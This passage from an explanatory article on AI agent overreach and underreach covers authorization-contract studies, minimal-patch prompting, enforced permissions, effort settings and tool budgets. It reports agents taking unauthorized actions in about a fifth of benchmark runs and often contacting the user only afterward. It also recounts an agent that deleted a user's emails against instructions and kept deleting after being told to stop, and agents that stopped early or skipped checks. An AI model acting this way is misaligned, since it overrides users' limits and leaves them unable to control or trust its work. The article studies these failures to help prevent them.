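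OpenHands' advantage also nearly disappeared when Zhang and colleagues later tested four newer models in three harnesses. They found overreach in 18.1% of runs in OpenHands, 19.7% in OpenAI's Agents SDK and 19.6% in Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK. They used a newer version of OpenHands, and most of their tasks didn't involve programming. A harness that restrains an agent on one set of tasks may not restrain it on another.

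### When nobody states the limit

Zhang and colleagues wrote authorization contracts for 286 tasks, based on 44 documented cases of real agents overreaching. Agents could complete every task without overreaching, but nothing physically stopped them from overreaching. They overreached in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the model, its settings and the harness.

Each task included something that might lead the agent to overstep, so these figures are not estimates for everyday use. They may also miss some overreach, since the judge looked only for the actions listed in each contract.

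Agents took an unauthorized action in 19.1% of the runs that completed the task. Configurations that completed more tasks did not overreach more or less often than the others. In 87 pairs of tasks, one version pushed the agent to overstep with a malicious message and the other with an ordinary pressure, such as a tempting item next to the requested one. Agents overreached in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressure and 17.6% with the malicious message. Warning agents about hostile instructions would therefore address only part of the problem.

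Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether an instruction to stay in scope would help. They deliberately didn't tell the agent the limit, so the 19.2% measures how well agents infer unstated limits. A natural next experiment would be to run the same tasks with the contract's limits in the system prompt.

The agents could consult a simulated user. They overreached in 14.0% of the runs in which they did so before finishing, and in 21.6% of the other runs. This is only a correlation, and agents cautious enough to ask may be more restrained anyway. Agents also often asked too late. In 68% of the 313 runs in which an agent both overreached and contacted the user, it made contact only after its first unauthorized action.

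### Asking for smaller patches

The evidence on prompts that ask for small patches is mixed. Zhu, Lim and Kan cut excess edits by about a third by asking models to preserve existing code, but they tested only single functions. In *Refine After Generation*, Luo, Keung and colleagues (2026) looked at whole repositories. They compared patches from 28 systems on SWE-bench Verified, counting only tasks that each system had solved.

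In one study, systems whose prompts explicitly asked for minimal patches changed an average of 209% more lines than the developers did. Systems with no such instruction changed 191% more, and systems with only implicit guidance changed 50% more. Goel and colleagues cite the study as showing that asking for minimal patches in the prompt barely helps.

The comparison can't establish whether the instruction affects patch size, because the systems also differ in their models, tools and methods. Some developers may have added the instruction because their agent was already writing large patches. The line counts also include tests and scripts for reproducing bugs, which an agent might keep writing even when asked for a minimal fix. Luo and colleagues describe the result as an association rather than a causal effect.

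Another experiment tested the effect of a prompt more directly. A second model was given the finished patches from four coding systems, along with the issue and the surrounding code, and was told to make the patches more concise. The table shows how many of 500 tasks the patches solved and, in parentheses, how many more lines they changed than the developers' patches.

| System that wrote the patch | Original | Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted | Qwen3.5-27B, prompted | Qwen3.5-27B, trained |
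|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless | 254 (+18%) | 215 (+1%) | 260 (+2%) | 258 (−10%) |
| SWE-agent | 333 (+691%) | 303 (+42%) | 291 (+62%) | 357 (+25%) |
| Moatless | 354 (+133%) | 310 (+22%) | 304 (+26%) | 350 (+5%) |
| OpenHands | 359 (+127%) | 330 (+8%) | 317 (+59%) | 363 (−3%) |

Prompting made the patches smaller, but Sonnet's versions solved 29 to 44 fewer tasks per system, so it had often removed or altered code that the fix needed. RECAP's trained Qwen model usually made the patches smaller still, and nearly as many of them worked as before, or more.

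After training on examples of concise patches, the Qwen model's patches solved an average of 276 tasks, compared with 293 for the untrained model and 325 for the original patches. A second stage trained the model to prefer the developer's patch over its own attempts, and the average rose to 332. A request to be concise doesn't specify which code is safe to remove, and the second stage seems to have taught the model some of that.

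### When prompts fail

An instruction can also fail because it conflicts with another one. OpenAI gives the example of a medical scheduling agent whose prompt forbids booking an appointment without the patient's consent but also tells it to assign urgent patients a slot without contacting them. According to the guide, GPT-5 wastes reasoning trying to reconcile such contradictions. A developer who combines "never stop to ask" with "confirm before deleting files" creates a similar conflict.

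A long task can also push the instruction out of the agent's context. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes a case from February 2026. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest emails to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she said so. The same setup had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. On her much larger real inbox, the agent started deleting emails and continued after she told it to stop.

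The software appears to have dropped the instruction when it condensed the conversation to make room for more email, although the account is secondhand and the cause is uncertain. If that is what happened, it would probably have dropped a more strongly worded instruction too. A harness can reduce this risk by repeating the limit after each summary, but the agent still has to obey it.

### What enforced permissions add

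An instruction in the prompt makes an action less likely, whereas restricting the agent's permissions in the harness can make it impossible. Suppose an agent would delete a file it shouldn't in 10% of runs, and an instruction lowers this to 1%. The user can still expect ten such deletions over 1,000 runs. If the harness gives the agent read-only access to those files, the user should expect none, even if the agent loses track of the instruction or misinterprets it.

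Restricting an agent's permissions works only if the restriction covers every way the agent could take the action. Removing a delete tool accomplishes little if the agent can still delete files from the command line.

An enforced approval step also ensures that the agent asks before it acts, because the harness holds the tool call until the user answers. An agent that is only instructed to ask may delete the emails first and mention it afterward, as happened with many of the late questions in Zhang and colleagues' runs.

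Permissions usually apply to tools, files or kinds of action, while the limits of a request depend on its purpose. An agent asked to fix the function `parse_date` needs write access to the file that contains it, and that access also lets the agent rewrite `format_date` in the same file. Ordinary file permissions can't restrict the agent to one function, but a sentence in the prompt can tell it to change only `parse_date`.

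*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* illustrates the same difficulty outside programming with a simulated day in which participants supervise a personal agent through 18 actions. Eleven are necessary for the day's goals and seven are overreach. Spending money, sending information and deleting things are each sometimes necessary and sometimes overreach. A rule that blocks all deletions would therefore cause underreach, and a rule that requires approval would leave the user to judge each case. Only access to private data could be blocked without losing necessary work, because every such action in the scenario is overreach.

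Denying an agent a permission can also block its task, so the agent still needs to have learned to stop and report the block instead of looking for another route.

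## Reasoning effort and tool budgets

Users can also adjust how much work an agent puts into a task. Many developers offer an effort setting with levels such as low, medium and high, and the model's weights are the same at every level. OpenAI's setting for GPT-5 controls how hard the model thinks and how readily it calls tools. Claude's setting covers every token the model produces, including tool calls and messages to the user. Anthropic's *Effort* calls it "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", so a model at low effort may still think for a while about a hard problem.

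A budget stated in the prompt, such as "use at most two tool calls", is an instruction that the model may ignore, while a limit enforced by the harness stops the third call whatever the model does. Suppose an agent fixing `parse_date` spends one call reading the file and another editing it. If it then judges a test necessary, it can still run one under a stated budget but not under an enforced limit.

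### What the effort setting changes

At lower effort, Claude models tend to make fewer tool calls, combine several operations into one call and start work without explaining a plan. They also think less. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, a model at high effort almost always thinks before responding, but at low effort it skips thinking on simple tasks.

Hallie (2026) adds in *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* that effort affects how many files the agent reads, how much it verifies and how far it gets before checking in with the user. At low effort, the agent tends to ask for missing context rather than use tokens to look for it.

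She recommends raising the effort if the agent skipped a file, didn't run the tests or abandoned a refactor partway through. If the agent had the information, clearly tried and still failed, she recommends a more capable model. This is close to the distinction between underreach and inability, since more effort helps only if the agent could have done the work.

Effort levels aren't equivalent across models or providers. Sonnet 5.5 does a different amount of thinking than Sonnet 5 at the same level, and Opus 4.7 keeps to its level more strictly than Opus 4.6. FutureSearch notes that some settings cap the tokens a model uses for thinking, while others adjust its depth of reasoning without a cap.

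### How a model can learn effort levels

Hallie says that Anthropic trained its models to behave differently at each effort level, and that the model receives the level as part of the request. She doesn't describe the training, and OpenAI's guides don't explain how GPT-5 learned to follow its effort levels.

One method that could work is a length penalty that depends on the level named in the prompt. If an attempt takes $n$ steps at effort level $e$, its reward would be

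$$R = \text{success} - c_e\,n$$

with a higher price $c_e$ at low effort than at high effort. INTELLECT-2's training with stated target lengths is a published relative of this idea.

Suppose running `parse_date` on a string of spaces raises an agent's chance of success by 2 percentage points, and full success earns 100 points. If training deducts 0.5 points per step at high effort and 3 points at low effort, it reinforces the check at high effort and discourages it at low effort. The model learns different habits for each level. Developers could get a similar effect by fine-tuning on short trajectories labeled "low" and longer ones labeled "high".

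### Does lower effort reduce overreach?

Anthropic's documentation suggests that the effort setting can affect whether a model overreaches or underreaches. At lower effort, Opus 4.7 limits its work to what the user asked for. Anthropic's lesson on the setting lists work that expands past the request as a sign of too much effort, and long work that ends early as a sign of too little. A model at high effort may also reach a correct answer, keep checking it, and then wrongly abandon it.

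OpenAI's *Model guidance* for GPT-5.5 similarly warns that higher effort can lead to unnecessary searching if the prompt has weak stopping criteria or gives open-ended access to tools. An unnecessary search wastes tokens, but it's overreach only if the agent looks at something it isn't authorized to access.

Neither company reports how often its models make unrequested changes at each level. The best outside evidence comes from Zhu, Lim and Kan, who found that more reasoning didn't reliably change over-editing, but they tested only single functions.

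The step penalties from the training example show why lower effort could either reduce or increase overreach. Suppose an agent can rewrite `parse_time` in two extra steps, which raises its chance of success by 1.5 points. At high effort the penalty for the two steps is 1 point, so training slightly favors the rewrite. At low effort the penalty is 6 points, so training discourages the rewrite, and in this case lower effort reduces overreach.

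But narrow edits sometimes need more work than broad ones. Suppose an agent can read the code that calls all three date functions, learn that only `parse_date` ever receives blank text, and fix that function alone. This takes six steps and works 90% of the time. Or it can add input checks to all three functions without looking, which takes two steps and works 82% of the time. At a price of $c$ points per step, the narrow fix has the higher expected reward when

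$$90 - 6c > 82 - 2c$$

or when $c$ is below 2. At high effort the narrow fix wins by 87 points to 81, and at low effort the broad one wins by 76 to 72. An agent trained this way would read less at low effort and edit more widely.

Researchers could measure the effect of reasoning effort by running tasks with authorization contracts at every effort level. They would count completed tasks, checks and forbidden actions separately, because a drop in total tool calls wouldn't show which steps the agent had skipped.

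### Budgets stated in the prompt

OpenAI's prompting guide for GPT-5 suggests a tool budget for developers who want the model to explore very little. Its sample prompt allows "an absolute maximum of 2 tool calls" for gathering context. The guide also recommends adding a clause that lets the model proceed while still uncertain, which makes the limit easier to obey.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 Troubleshooting Guide* offers a broader cap for agents that call too many tools. It allows two calls per user request unless new information makes more strictly necessary. On the date bug, reading and editing the file would use up both calls. A third call to run a test might not qualify for the exception, because the agent would still be looking for new information.

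The later guidance for GPT-5.5 replaces the number with stopping rules. It tells the model to make one broad search for ordinary questions and to search again only for specific reasons, such as a missing fact or a document it has to read. A separate instruction tells coding agents to run the most relevant tests after making changes, so the guidance limits exploration without limiting checks. OpenAI doesn't report success rates with and without these prompts, so they're best read as advice from experience.

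Budgets can also cover a whole task. With Anthropic's *Task budgets*, a developer gives the model an advisory token budget for its thinking, tool calls, tool results and output, and the model sees a running countdown. Hallie says the models are trained to treat the budget as guidance and to finish their work as they approach it. A budget that is too small could therefore cause underreach even though nothing forces the agent to stop. Similarly, Devoto and colleagues found that Opus 5.5 usually answered after its first warning that the context was nearly full.

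A visible count of remaining tool calls can also help an agent use a large budget. *Budget-Aware Tool-Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025), a study of web-search agents by Google researchers, found that allowing more tool calls did little by itself because the agents didn't keep track of how many they had left. They performed better when a small addition to the harness regularly showed them their remaining budget. The tasks involved finding answers, so the results provide little evidence about whether a visible budget affects unrequested actions.

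### Limits the harness enforces

The `max_tokens` setting caps a model's output, including its thinking, and cuts off any response that reaches the cap. If a developer raises the effort level without raising the cap, longer thinking can use up the tokens needed for the answer or the next tool call. For agentic coding with Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic recommends setting the cap to the model's maximum of 128,000 tokens.

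*Budgets* (Avilla, 2026) describes a spending limit for unattended agents, which might otherwise keep rerunning an unreliable test until morning. When a session reaches the limit, the platform pauses it, and the developer can raise or remove the limit. The work is still unfinished, but the developer finds out and can decide whether to continue.

None of these limits controls scope. An agent with two tool calls can use the first to delete a file.

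### The dispute over Claude Code's default

In early 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become careless and was giving up too soon. In one of the most detailed complaints, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, benvanik (2026) had Claude analyze 234,760 tool calls from his own sessions between January 30 and April 1. The best-known result is that file reads per edit fell from 6.6 to 2.0.

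| Period | File reads per edit | Edits to files not recently read | Whole-file writes, as a share of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 30 to February 12 | 6.6 | 6.2% | 4.9% |
| February 13 to March 7 | 2.8 | 24.2% | – |
| March 8 to March 23 | 2.0 | 33.7% | 10.0% |

The first column divides all file reads by all edits, so the ratio can fall because the agent reads less or edits more. It doesn't count the files the agent read before each edit. Reads fell from 46.5% to 31.0% of all tool calls, while edits rose from 7.1% to 15.4%. The increase in edits therefore lowered the ratio more than the decrease in reads did.

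The other two columns show behavior more like that of the agent in the worked example, which skips the reading and makes a broader change. Lower effort may have caused this, depending on the dates.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes. Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium on March 4 and restored it on April 7. On March 26, it introduced a bug that deleted the model's earlier reasoning on every turn in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, so the agent forgot why it had made its choices. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10. From April 16 to April 20, the system prompt told the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and, in most cases, at most 100 words in its final response. A later test that removed individual lines from the prompt revealed a 3% drop on one evaluation.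 As InfoQ notes, the model's weights didn't change.

Most of the fall in file reads came before all three. The weekly ratio fell from 5.2 in the week of February 9 to 2.8 a week later. It was 2.5 in the week the default changed and 2.2 the week after. Medium effort may have contributed to that last decline, but the drop from 6.6 to 2.0 doesn't measure its effect. The logs also end before Anthropic restored the default, so we can't tell from them whether the agent went back to reading more.

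benvanik blamed a reduction in thinking, which he linked to an update that hid the model's reasoning from users. Boris, a member of the Claude Code team who posts on Hacker News as bcherny, replied that the update changed only the display. He pointed to two other changes, the new default, which he dates to March 3, and a switch to adaptive thinking on February 9, when Opus 4.6 came out. With adaptive thinking, the model decides for itself how long to think.

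The February switch fits the timing of the fall better. Another user's sessions also provide some evidence against adaptive thinking. bcherny read five transcripts, all run at high effort, and found that the model invented details on turns where it did no reasoning but was right on turns with deep reasoning. He suggested turning adaptive thinking off as a temporary fix. One user who tried this reported a huge improvement, and another kept getting poor results.

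However, benvanik's workload also changed. He ran one to three sessions at a time in February, then five to more than ten, across ten projects. His logs contain 1,498 requests to the model for all of February and 11,721 for March 7 alone, so the weekly ratios for February rest on little data. The first period contains only about 1,160 edits and the last about 14,900, based on the percentages in the table. New projects may need more writing and less reading. Agents were also delegating research to other agents by March, so one agent may sometimes have edited a file that another had read.

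His evidence of early stopping has a similar weakness. He wrote a script that made the agent continue whenever it used phrases such as "good stopping point" or "should I continue?". The script was triggered 173 times after March 8 and never before. But he wrote it in response to this behavior, so the earlier count may be zero only because the script didn't exist yet.

### Cost pressure after training

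Anthropic concluded that lowering the default effort level was a mistake, and its reasons for doing so show how pressure to save time and tokens can produce underreach without any retraining. At high effort, Opus 4.6 used a lot of tokens and sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In internal tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results but was much faster on most tasks. It also let users do more before reaching their usage limits.

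A small average loss can hide a large one for some users. Suppose that 95 of every 100 tasks are short and succeed just as often at medium effort, while the other five are long and their success rate falls from 80% to 50%. The average success rate falls by only 1.5 percentage points, but someone who works mainly on long tasks will see the agent fail far more often.

Users could have switched back to high effort. Anthropic announced the change in the program and later added startup notices and an effort selector, but most users stayed on medium. The default therefore largely determined how much checking users got, even for those who would have waited longer for more.

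Money was also a concern at the time. Fortune (2026) quotes Anthropic's head of growth saying that usage patterns had "changed fundamentally" since the company designed its subscription plans. Anthropic attributes the lower default to delays and token use, and doesn't say that a shortage of computing capacity contributed.

Lower effort can also save less than it seems to. If an agent skips a check that takes 2,000 tokens, and in one case out of ten the user later needs 30,000 tokens to fix the result, skipping the check saves 2,000 tokens but adds an average of 3,000 later. The user also loses time. A company that measures tokens per request would see only the saving.

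Anthropic has since made medium the default reasoning effort for Opus 5.5, one level below the default for Opus 5. This doesn't necessarily mean that Opus 5.5 does less checking, because the levels differ between models.
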